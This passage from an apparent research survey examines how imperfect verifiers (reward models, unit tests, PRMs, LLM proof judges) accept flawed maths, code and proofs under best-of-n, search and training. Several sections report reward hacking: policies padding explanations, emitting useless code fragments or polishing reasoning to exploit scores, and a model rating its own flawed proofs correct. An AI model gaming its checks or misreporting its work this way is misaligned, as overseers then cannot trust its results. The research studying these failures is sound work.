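∫₀¹ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du

Tail calibration concerns the shape of Q near u = 1. If Q never falls as the rank rises, drawing more samples never lowers accuracy. If Q rises and then falls, accuracy may do the same as samples are added, but it can't change direction more often than Q does.

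The formula explains why a problem may go unnoticed until n is large. At n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. A defect in the top 0.1% can change accuracy by less than ten percentage points at n = 100, but at n = 5,000 the winner comes from that region 99% of the time. Accuracy that is still rising at 100 samples may therefore not keep rising up to 5,000.

If a verifier's score is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, plus an error, the result of best-of-n at large n depends on how common extreme errors are.

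| Type of error | Solutions with extremely high scores | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Almost all correct | Rises towards 100% |
| Laplace, with more frequent large errors | Correct and wrong in a fixed ratio | Levels off |
| Heavy-tailed, with occasional huge errors | As mixed as the policy's ordinary output | Returns to p |
| Normal, but more variable for wrong solutions | Almost all wrong | Can fall below p |

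With Laplace errors, accuracy has a ceiling, as it does with a verifier that only accepts or rejects. If the errors have a scale of 0.5, a correct solution is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as a wrong one to get an extreme score, and with p = 0.2 accuracy levels off at 65%. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score almost always comes from a very large error, which is equally likely for correct and wrong solutions.

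In the last row, scores vary more for wrong solutions than for correct ones. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for wrong solutions and 0.5 for correct ones, with p = 0.2, a solution that scores 1 is correct 45% of the time, but one that scores 3 is correct only 1.5% of the time. PRMs could have errors of this kind, since flawed solutions can go wrong in many unusual ways and PRM scores are less reliable on unusual text. However, Gui and colleagues didn't test any PRMs.

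In one study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 solutions to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K, and four reward models that score whole solutions ranked them. When the reward models received both the question and the solution, none of the best-of-n curves showed a statistically clear decline.

In one experiment, the model Tulu-3 8B ranked MATH-500 solutions without the questions. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had dropped six percentage points by n = 256. Solutions with scores in the top 1% were correct less often than average, as the theory requires. The decline largely disappeared when the researchers masked the question but kept its place in the conversation, so the missing question may not be the cause. They suspect that the changed chat format contributed.

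In a second test, Gui and colleagues used public data in which 13 reward models had scored 32 responses per prompt on five tasks. The responses with the top eighth of scores were worse than average in 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in programming. The researchers then chose a limit on n using half of the data and tested it on the other half. The limit raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on those six combinations, but by only 0.85 over all 65. An ordinary measure of ranking accuracy identified the risky cases about as well as their own measure of the tail.

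These results are reassuring for outcome-level reward models in mathematics, but only up to 256 samples. A test that stopped there would have missed the decline in Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, whose accuracy didn't start to fall until after 400.

### A task where the reasoning can be checked exactly

Measuring errors at the top of the score range requires reliable verdicts on many solutions, and for mathematical reasoning, experts have to provide them. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing a task in which a program can score the reasoning exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A language model must explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, the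 program can find every smallest set of features that settles the decision and compare these sets with the explanation.

They then measured the selection error of imperfect verifiers on explanations of known quality. Selection error is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error.

| Verifier | What it rewards | Selection error |
|---|---|---|
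| Outcome-only | The right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.504 |
| Sufficiency | Cited features that are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 |
| Recall-only | Citing the relevant features, with no penalty for others | 0.132 |
| Exact | The correct features and no others | 0.000 |

The outcome-only verifier does no better than chance at separating good explanations from bad ones, because both can contain the right decision and so get the same score. It accepts sound and unsound explanations equally often, so in the ceiling formula (1 − β)/α is 1 and the ceiling is p. Best-of-n with such a verifier can find the right decision, but among explanations that already have it, extra samples don't improve the reasons.

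The sufficiency verifier can't detect when an explanation is padded with unnecessary features, because an explanation that cites all ten features always contains enough of them to settle the decision.

Selection error describes a choice between two candidates and may not predict what happens with hundreds. The made-up verifier whose accuracy fell to 20% has a selection error of only 0.18 when choosing between a correct solution and a wrong one. In synthetic tests, Gui and colleagues likewise found a verifier that ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly but still failed at large n.

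Arunkumar and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on each verifier's score, rather than running best-of-n, and tracked the exact score alongside it. When trained on the sufficiency verifier's score, the model learned to cite more and more features. By the end, that verifier scored its explanations 0.940, while their exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score raised that score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

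In the paper's main set of runs, verifiers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as verifiers that underrated them, for the same amount of ranking error. Overrating also did more damage in a second set, but those runs did not confirm the size of the difference. This supports the view that false acceptance is the more harmful mistake, at least in training. However, the paper also cites an experiment on GSM8K in which random false rejections did more damage than random false acceptances, possibly because a policy can learn to exploit a consistent mistake, such as ignoring padding, but not a random one.

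### Why search meets the errors earlier

In best-of-n, the verifier chooses among finished solutions. Verifier-guided search scores partial solutions, so that the policy doesn't continue unpromising ones. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared this kind of search with repeated sampling in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*.

The experiments used beam search, in which the policy generated eight possible next steps for each partial solution the verifier had kept. The policies were Mistral 7B (2023) and DeepSeekMath 7B (2024). One verifier was a value model trained on final answers, and the other was a PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data.

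The comparison measured coverage (Pass@N). On GSM8K, search guided by the PRM led by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one finished solution. Repeated sampling was ahead at 16 solutions and led by about five points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling led by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions. The table shows how the result varied with difficulty for DeepSeekMath. Positive numbers mean that search did better.

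| MATH level | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Search is usually meant to help with hard problems, but these are where it fell furthest behind.

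One reason is that beam search gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake that can't be undone. If the verifier keeps at least one promising partial solution in 95% of its selections, the chance that one survives ten rounds is only about 60%. Once it has discarded every promising beginning, the policy can't get them back by continuing the remaining ones. In best-of-n, a wrongly low score for one sound solution leaves the others in the running, so if the verifier never accepts a wrong solution, false rejections only mean that more samples are needed.

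Search also selects more strongly than best-of-n with the same number of finished solutions. In this experiment, a search that finished 32 solutions chose among 256 partial ones at every step, while best-of-32 compares 32 solutions once. Search therefore reaches the extreme scores, where a verifier may be least reliable, with far fewer finished solutions. The samples are no longer independent, because the verifier can keep several continuations of one overrated beginning, all of which share its mistake.

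Yu and colleagues examined the failures of the search guided by the value model. In 77% to 89% of them, the verifier at some step discarded all the promising partial solutions the policy had produced. They counted a partial solution as promising if at least one of 4 continuations (on GSM8K) or 16 (on MATH) reached the right answer. Hard Monte Carlo labels use the same test, so some of these partial solutions probably contained errors that the policy recovered from by luck.

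The size of repeated sampling's advantage also depends on using coverage as the measure, which suits formal proofs because a program can identify a correct one. When a system has to give one answer and the same imperfect verifier picks it, best-of-n misses some of the correct answers it sampled too, and the comparison doesn't show which method would do better. Yu and colleagues also note that mislabelled steps in the *Math-Shepherd* data may have weakened their PRM, and they didn't test larger verifiers.

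Two methods relied less on the verifier. The first chose partial solutions at random, with higher odds for higher scores, and increased the share of selections that kept a promising one by up to 11.8 percentage points. The second finished each partial solution once and used the verifier's score for the finished solution instead of its score for the partial one. This helped in all four settings, by between 1.7 and 6.0 points, so the verifier seems to have judged finished solutions better than unfinished ones. However, the second method requires the policy to complete every candidate at every step, which uses much of the computation that pruning was supposed to save.

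## Do verifiers of code accept flawed reasoning too?

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics, where the outcome check compares a final answer with a known one. For a program, the outcome check is usually a set of unit tests, which compare the program's output with the expected output on particular inputs. A wrong program can pass these tests, so false acceptance can begin with the outcome check.

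### A wrong program that passes its tests

MBPP contains about 1,000 short Python problems with three tests each. One problem is to count the non-empty substrings of a string, including repeats. A three-letter string has three substrings that start at the first letter, two that start at the second and one that starts at the third, so the answer is six. One of Cohere's Command models wrote a program that adds up these numbers, but first multiplies each by how often the letter at that position occurs in the whole string.

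| String | The program's sum | Result | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 1×3 + 1×2 + 1×1 | 6 | 6 |
| aba | 2×3 + 1×2 + 2×1 | 10 | 6 |
| aaa | 3×3 + 3×2 + 3×1 | 18 | 6 |

The multiplication is unjustified, but it doesn't change the result when every letter occurs once. The program passed MBPP's tests, so none of those tests can have used a string with a repeated letter.

The mistake resembles crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, where a wrong method happens to give the right answer. But a program has to work on every input, so each extra test is another chance to expose a wrong method. A varied set of tests can therefore be a stricter check than a single final answer.

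Tests also don't check the reasoning a model writes before its program. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, read such reasoning and found that some programs passed although the reasoning was flawed, while others failed over a detail such as a missing import although the reasoning was sound. They call this mismatch small but important and give no rate.

### Resampling until the tests pass

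A simple way to use tests as a verifier is to let the policy write programs until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*), measured how often a passing program is wrong. They used MBPP and HumanEval, a set of 164 similar problems. They took the original tests as the verifier and used the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to judge whether a program was correct. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, ranged from CodeGen to GPT-4o and wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

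On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. Many of these models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that pass the tests despite being wrong. The ceiling formula for best-of-n predicts the same pattern without this assumption. If the tests accept the same share of every model's wrong programs, a model that writes more wrong programs will also have a larger share of them among its programs that pass.

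The same reasoning explains why later attempts are less trustworthy. In a simplified model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. The policy solves easy tasks in 87% of attempts and hard ones in 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures give the following results.

| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard, if all earlier attempts failed the tests | Correct programs among those accepted at this attempt |
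|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | over 99% | 38% |

Resampling would raise accuracy from 56% to at most 72%. Each attempt still adds some correct programs, but also wrong ones, which may do harm if someone uses them. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy in this model is to stop after two attempts. If it does ten times as much harm, the best policy is to make no attempts.

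In the experiments, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for the four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested. With smaller penalties, the best number varied widely between models, because the share of wrong programs rose steeply with further attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only slowly for the Code Llama and Command models. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for this difference.

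Some of the "wrong" programs were wrong only in a narrow sense. One generated a correct sequence of numbers but ran too slowly for the extended tests. Another stopped with an error on an empty list, a case many of these tasks leave ambiguous. The extended tests had faults too, and the researchers excluded 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. The study also relied on human-written tests, which developers often don't have. Tests written by a language model might reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

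### Running the program or scoring its text

A learned verifier can score a program without running it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compared this approach with running the program in a small controlled experiment. Each of 60 tasks had a hidden program of four instructions, drawn from a set of six: add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, negate and square. A candidate program's true score was the share of eight inputs on which its output matched the hidden program's.

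One verifier ran each candidate on the eight inputs. The other used a linear formula, fitted to 1,000 scored random programs per task, to predict a program's score from its length and how often each instruction and each pair of neighbouring instructions occurred. With a single sample (n = 1), the average true score was 0.079 for both verifiers. Selection by execution reached 0.831 at n = 2,048. Selection by the linear formula peaked near n = 512 and ended at 0.104, although the winning program's predicted score kept rising.

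The comparison comes from one pair of authors, and its design favours execution. The verifier that runs programs uses the same eight inputs as the true score, so unlike MBPP's tests, it can't accept a wrong program. The learned verifier is also far simpler than a PRM and judges whole programs rather than steps.

Reddy M and Karmakar then repeated the experiment with ten instructions and about ten billion possible programs, and the decline did not recur. The average true score of the simple verifier's selections levelled off, at 0.191 for n = 256 and 0.184 for n = 4,096. With a stronger learned verifier, the average kept rising, from 0.056 to 0.357. So a learned score can fail under heavy selection, but this experiment doesn't show that it must.

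They also tested language models as judges of real code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote up to 48 programs per problem, and Haiku itself and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them without running them. With two samples per MBPP problem, the program that Haiku picked earned 84% of the true score of the best one available. With 32 samples this fell to 73%. For Sonnet it went from 86% to 82%, a change small enough to be chance. (A falling percentage doesn't mean that the chosen programs got worse, because the best available program improves as n grows.)

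On 13% of the problems where the programs differed in quality, Haiku also gave 0.8 or more to a program whose true score was 0.2 or less. Nobody had asked the policy to deceive the judge, so ordinary variation among 32 programs was enough to produce these false acceptances. The test provides little evidence about hard programming, however. The researchers excluded half of the MBPP problems and 89% of the HumanEval problems because all the sampled programs earned the same true score.

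Training against a fixed learned score did much more damage. Researchers trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters to write MBPP programs, using a simple formula to compute its reward from features of the code. The predicted score rose from 0.442 to 0.615, while the true score rose to 0.617 and then fell to 0.063 as the policy began writing useless fragments of about 17 tokens. When the researchers ran a tenth of the new programs and refitted the formula every 25 training steps, the true score ended at 0.397, compared with 0.460 for a policy rewarded by execution throughout. These figures come from one run of each kind.

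### What counts as a step in code

Researchers have used very different units as steps. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (2024) trained a PRM to score each line and added its scores to the reward from unit tests. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) also scores lines. According to Fan and colleagues, it obtains labels by altering programs and checking them with a compiler and tests.

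The accuracy of such labels depends on the tests. Suppose a program should return the positive numbers in a list, but an altered line makes it return zeros too. If no test includes a zero, the altered line is labeled "correct".

A single line can also be too small to judge. Whether it's right to set a running total to 0 depends on what later lines do with it. *Reasoning Through Execution* (2024) found feedback on finished programs more effective than feedback on lines, and attributed this to the limited information in unfinished work. It also questioned whether code needs trained PRMs at all. *FunPRM* (2026) uses a larger unit, the function, as a step. It points out that CodePRM, a 2025 verifier that treats sentences of a plan as steps, can't score a partial solution because it needs the results of running the program.

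For AI agents that work on software projects, a step can be a whole feature. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives each feature, version upgrade or migration its own tests, and a step earns 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. Most of these test sets also cover behaviour from earlier steps, which catches later changes that break earlier work, but a mistake the original tests missed may go unnoticed again. The reward depends on what the code does, so it doesn't show whether the agent's reasoning was sound.

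Some systems replace learned step scores with exact checks. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) does this for translating code between programming languages, using checkers that need no labels or training. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) combines line-level penalties from a compiler and ESLint, a tool that flags suspicious code, with those from a language model judge. An exact check can still miss errors outside its scope. The substring program has valid syntax and returns a whole number, so a compiler would accept it.

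In code, Monte Carlo labels can be wrong for an additional reason. Chen and colleagues, whose SAPO method trains a small policy and its verifier together, count a step as correct if at least one continuation produces a program that passes every test. A wrong step can therefore get a positive label if the policy later repairs the mistake, as also happens in mathematics, or if the finished program is wrong but the tests don't catch the error.

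Suppose the policy never recovers from a wrong step, but the tests accept a quarter of the resulting programs. If a step is labelled correct when at least one of eight continuations passes, this step is labelled correct with probability 1 − 0.75^8 = 0.90. This assumes the programs pass or fail independently. In practice, continuations of one wrong step often share the same bug, so good tests will usually reject them all and poor tests may accept them all.

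### Rewarding the reasoning only when the program passes

Fan and colleagues tried to reward good reasoning without letting the policy exploit the scorer. Their method, called Posterior-GRPO in an earlier version of the paper, gives 1 point for the right format, 1 point if the program passes every test, and a score between 0 and 1 for the reasoning. The reasoning score counts only if the program passes. Four invented solutions show how this rule differs from simply adding the three scores.

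| Solution | Reasoning score | Plain sum | With the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, sound reasoning | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Passes, flawed reasoning | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Fails, polished reasoning | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Fails, clumsy reasoning | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

A failing program never gets a higher reward than a passing one under either rule. But the training method, GRPO, compares solutions to the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If every program for a hard problem fails, the plain sum still gives the highest reward to the most polished reasoning, and the policy can learn to raise its reasoning score without solving anything. With the condition, all the failing programs get the same reward.

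When Fan and colleagues used the plain sum, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1 within 50 training steps while accuracy stagnated. A softer version, which weighted the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, also did worse than the strict condition. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the strict condition averaged 58.5% on a group of coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when trained on tests and format alone.

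The condition protects against polished reasoning for programs that fail, but only the scorer can catch flawed reasoning for programs that pass. To test the scorer, the team built LCB-RB, a set of 219 pairs, each with one sound piece of reasoning and one with a clear logical flaw. GPT-4o filtered the candidates, and two team members checked them independently, with substantial agreement.

| Model | Picks the sound reasoning (LCB-RB) | Picks the correct program (RewardBench) |
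|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.9% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 63.7% | 98.1% |
| Fan and colleagues' scorer, 7B | 62.6% | 88.6% |
| EURUS-RM-7B | 57.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50.7% | 77.6% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. The models were much better at recognising correct programs than sound reasoning, although RewardBench is older and some models may have seen its problems in training. With 219 pairs, each figure in the first column has a margin of error of six or seven points, so the top three are effectively tied. The models are not recent, and a current reasoning model might do considerably better.

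### Human step labels are scarce

The pairs in LCB-RB compare whole pieces of reasoning, so they don't measure whether a verifier can find the wrong step. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark from MBPP to measure this. It contains 1,499 solutions, and GPT-4o marked the first wrong step in each. On this benchmark, their PRM often did better than an ORM, whose accuracy tended to fall after a few rounds of training. The policies had at most two billion parameters.

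They also compared the verifier's prediction about the first error with the results of sampling continuations. After three rounds of training, the two differed more often in code than in mathematics for every policy.

| Policy | Disagreement, GSM8K | Disagreement, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 54.6% | 67.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.5% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.4% | 63.3% |

The verifiers may be worse at judging code, or the continuations may give less reliable labels there. Only human labels could separate these explanations.

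One recent PRM was tested on steps that people verified. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains it for the narrow task of writing a test that reveals the bug in a given program. Its accuracy on the verified steps was 77.1%, its precision 80.8% and its recall 78.6%. If "positive" means a correct step, these figures imply that the PRM accepted about 25% of wrong steps and rejected about 21% of correct ones. If "positive" means a wrong step, the two rates are reversed.

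Mathematics has far more step-level data than code, including the human labels in PRM800K and ProcessBench. Cost is one obstacle to collecting similar labels for code. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) leaves PRMs out of its comparison of code verifiers partly because step labels are expensive and partly because scoring every step is slow.

Most findings that researchers have checked in code concern whole programs. Imperfect tests limit what resampling can achieve, and a policy can exploit a learned score. Selecting by a learned score can also make results worse, as Gui and colleagues found on some programming tasks.

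The findings about steps have much less support for code. There seems to be no set of correct programs with flawed reasoning, like the ProcessBench solutions that reach right answers through flawed steps, so it is unclear how often PRMs approve such reasoning. There also doesn't seem to be a large set of human step labels for checking Monte Carlo labels for code, as Xie and colleagues did with PRM800K.

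## Do verifiers that reason before judging still accept flawed proofs?

A proof has no unit tests to run and no final answer to compare, so the only way to check it is to judge its reasoning. Most recent systems do this with generative verifiers, which write out an analysis before giving a verdict. These verifiers catch many errors that PRMs miss, but they still accept flawed proofs, and how many depends on the model, its instructions and the kind of proof.

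### How a generative verifier reaches a verdict

A generative verifier is often a general reasoning model prompted to check solutions, with no special training. The prompt contains the problem, the solution in numbered steps and a definition of a correct step. The model discusses the steps and then answers "yes" or "no" for each one.

A verifier that reasons before judging can work through checks in writing, as QwQ-32B-Preview did when it tested the false cosine identity with a number. It can also list a theorem's conditions and look for each one in the proof. Its instructions can set how strictly it judges, for example by telling it to count unproved claims as errors, whereas changing a PRM's standard usually means training it on new labels.

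These advantages don't guarantee fewer mistakes overall. On the planted errors in PRMBench, ThinkPRM-7B and GenPRM-7B accepted fewer wrong steps than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B but rejected more correct ones. The reasoning a verifier writes before judging can also contain errors.

### Why proofs are a harder test

Suppose the task is to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n². One attempt calculates 1 = 1, 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and concludes that the rule holds for every n. All of these statements are true, including the conclusion, but the attempt proves nothing beyond n = 3. A verifier that only looks for false statements will miss this flaw, because detecting it requires noticing that there is no argument for larger n.

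A proof task states the conclusion in advance, so sound and flawed attempts can end with the same true statement. The correctness of that statement therefore can't serve as the training target for an outcome reward model (ORM) or as the basis for Monte Carlo step labels.

### Hard2Verify

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests verifiers on this kind of work, using 80 problems from recent competitions, including the 2025 IMO and the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all frontier models at the time, wrote the benchmark's 200 solutions, which contain 1,860 steps. The paper classes 78.5% of the solutions as open-ended, compared with about 10% in ProcessBench.

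Fifty-two annotators, most of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, spent more than 500 hours labeling the steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained an error, left a gap in the logic or built on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 780 steps were wrong. Based on the published percentages, only 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong steps.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers. The table gives the error rates of eight of them.

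| Verifier | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | Flawed solutions accepted | Sound solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.3% | 5.6% | 6.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4% | 11.9% | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 32.7% | 5.2% | 17.1% | 19.0% |
| o3 | 37.7% | 4.9% | 24.1% | 9.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38.3% | 5.5% | 20.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3% | 2.5% | 41.1% | 2.4% |
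| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 77.9% | 10.5% | 22.0% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 89.9% | 1.6% | 83.5% | 2.4% |

When judging single steps, all 29 verifiers were biased towards acceptance: they accepted a larger share of the wrong steps than they rejected of the correct ones. The weakest generative verifiers approved nearly everything.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite bias on whole solutions. A solution fails if the verifier rejects any of its steps, and the flawed solutions averaged about five wrong steps, so a verifier could miss several and still reject the solution. The step rates also count valid algebra that follows from an earlier mistake as wrong, so GPT-5's 21.3% is not the share of original mistakes that it missed.

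GPT-5 sometimes rejected a flawed solution without correctly identifying its first error. When it judged every step, it rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the first step it rejected was the first error in only 107 of them. (These counts follow from the published percentages.) In the other 41, it either accepted the first error and rejected a later step, or rejected a sound step before reaching the first error.

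The trained PRMs did much worse. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's F1 for finding the first error fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify, where the model located the first error in 28% of the flawed solutions and accepted 56% of the sound ones. The fall can't be attributed to proofs alone, because the problems were also harder and stronger models had written the solutions. The PRM's percentages fit a set of 100 solutions, not 200, so it may have been tested on only half of the benchmark.

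Pandit and colleagues describe the PRM's score of 37.3 as worse than random guessing, which they put at 50. That baseline suits yes-or-no questions, but a verifier guessing which of nine steps contains the first error would be right far less than half the time. The score is therefore poor, but it doesn't show that the PRM had no skill.

When gpt-oss-120B reasoned at its highest setting instead of its lowest, its F1 on single steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. Since the model was the same in both settings, this is some evidence that the written reasoning improved its judgments. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over as many as 16 short checks brought almost no improvement.

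Many of the remaining false acceptances involve missing arguments. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as the same polynomial. That inference is invalid because different polynomials can be equal at a point, as x² and x are at x = 1. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step without mentioning the gap. It also accepted a proof by cases that omitted a case.

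Results also depend on which model wrote the proof. Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes were the easiest to catch, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were the hardest for both GPT-5 and Gemini itself. A false acceptance rate measured on one model's proofs may underestimate the rate on a stronger model's proofs.

### A second verifier to check the first

GPT-5's 41 misplaced objections point to a problem for training, because a verifier can earn its reward by giving the right verdict for the wrong reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem. Experts scored proofs 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fundamentally flawed. A verifier then learned to write an analysis and predict the score, with a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's score and s′ was the verifier's.

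If a proof deserves 0 because it omits a case, a verifier that overlooks the omission but invents an algebra mistake can still predict 0 and get the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore used expert-graded analyses to train a second verifier to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. They then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second's rating, so inventing flaws lowered the reward.

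The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. However, the second verifier supplied both these ratings and the reward, so some of the rise may come from analyses that it overrates. The accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same. The change made the objections more trustworthy, but these figures don't show that the verifier accepted fewer flawed proofs.

The second verifier mainly checks reported flaws, so we would expect it to miss flaws that the first verifier did not report. To catch more of these, Shao and colleagues had the first verifier analyse each proof many times. The second verifier checked every analysis that reported a problem, and a proof counted as correct only if the second verifier confirmed none of the reported problems. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotators entirely.

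Repeated analysis works well against flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. The system's most thorough search runs 64 analyses per proof. If each analysis independently has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, all 64 miss it only 0.1% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they all miss it 53% of the time. They always miss a flaw that the verifier never detects.

With this search, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, according to experts who assessed the highest-scoring proofs. The problems it fully solved had proofs that passed all 64 analyses. These results don't give a false acceptance rate, which would require experts to grade a large sample of the proofs that passed, including those for problems the model couldn't solve.

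Shao and colleagues also found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in a single response tended to rate the proof as correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They then trained the proof writer to assess its own work, rewarding it in part for honest assessments.

### Are frontier models necessary?

Running 64 analyses takes much less computation with a small model. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 families. The models judged proofs of olympiad-level problems from three datasets. Human experts had graded the proofs, and in two of the datasets a proof counted as correct only if it earned all seven points, so some of the "flawed" proofs had only small defects.

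Averaged over all prompts and datasets, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on correct and flawed proofs) ran from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort. Naik and colleagues summarise the gap as about 10%. Almost all of it came from false acceptance. The smaller models' false acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher on average, while their false rejection rate differed by only 1.1 points. (The paper calls an accepted flawed proof a false negative.)

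The smaller models were also up to about 25% less consistent, measured by how often three runs on the same proof gave the same verdict. Inconsistency matters when a policy can resubmit a proof, because a flawed proof that a judge accepts in 30% of runs has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. But high consistency doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that accepts every proof is perfectly consistent.

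The choice of prompt could matter more than the choice of model. A prompt that required strict step-by-step evaluation brought false acceptance close to zero for most models, but it also made them reject many correct proofs, and the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high effort dropped by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that judging step by step can make a model miss how the whole proof resolves an apparent problem in a single step.

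Many of the false acceptances came from two errors by the judge. One is to repeat the flawed reasoning and approve it. In one of the paper's examples, the proof combines inequalities in an invalid way. A simple mistake of this kind is to subtract one inequality from another: 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, but 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 0. The other error is to fill in a missing argument and then give the proof credit for it. A judge that is good at the mathematics may easily do this by accident.

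To test whether smaller models could detect these errors, Naik and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search for better prompts. It produced 12, including one that asks the judge to repair the proof and mark it incorrect if it needed repairs. GPT-OSS-120B found the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs with at least one of the 12 prompts, and in 108 with the strictest prompt alone. These counts are approximate because GPT-5 Mini wrote the descriptions of the errors and the researchers checked only 15 of them.

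Rejecting a proof whenever any one of these prompts yields a rejection would reject too many sound proofs. A second search therefore produced a panel of 12 calls using eight different prompts, which accepts a proof if at least eight of the calls accept it. The panel raised the balanced accuracy of the smaller models by up to 9.1% and their consistency by up to 15.9%. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times worked less well.

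Naik and colleagues conclude that frontier models aren't essential for verifying proofs. Their results support this for balanced accuracy but less clearly for false acceptance. On IMO-GradingBench, one of the three datasets, GPT-OSS-120B with the panel accepted 14% of flawed proofs, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort, while GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted 5%. The search had used 200 proofs from that dataset to tune the panel, which may have made the smaller model look better than it is.

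### Splitting a proof into self-contained parts

In a long proof, it's easy to lose track of what an earlier step established. One model-written solution to a 2024 IMO problem proves that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative. It later uses this result as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set {1, −2} doesn't contain the negative of either member, yet its members have different signs. A reader who doesn't look back at the earlier result could easily accept the later claim.

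*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method to expose such jumps. A language model rewrites the proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. In the IMO example, the earlier result appeared next to the argument that misused it, and the checker flagged the mismatch. A final call to the model decides which objections are serious. The procedure runs several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

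They compared the method with a model that reads the proof as it stands, on three sets of proofs.

| Test set | Size | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
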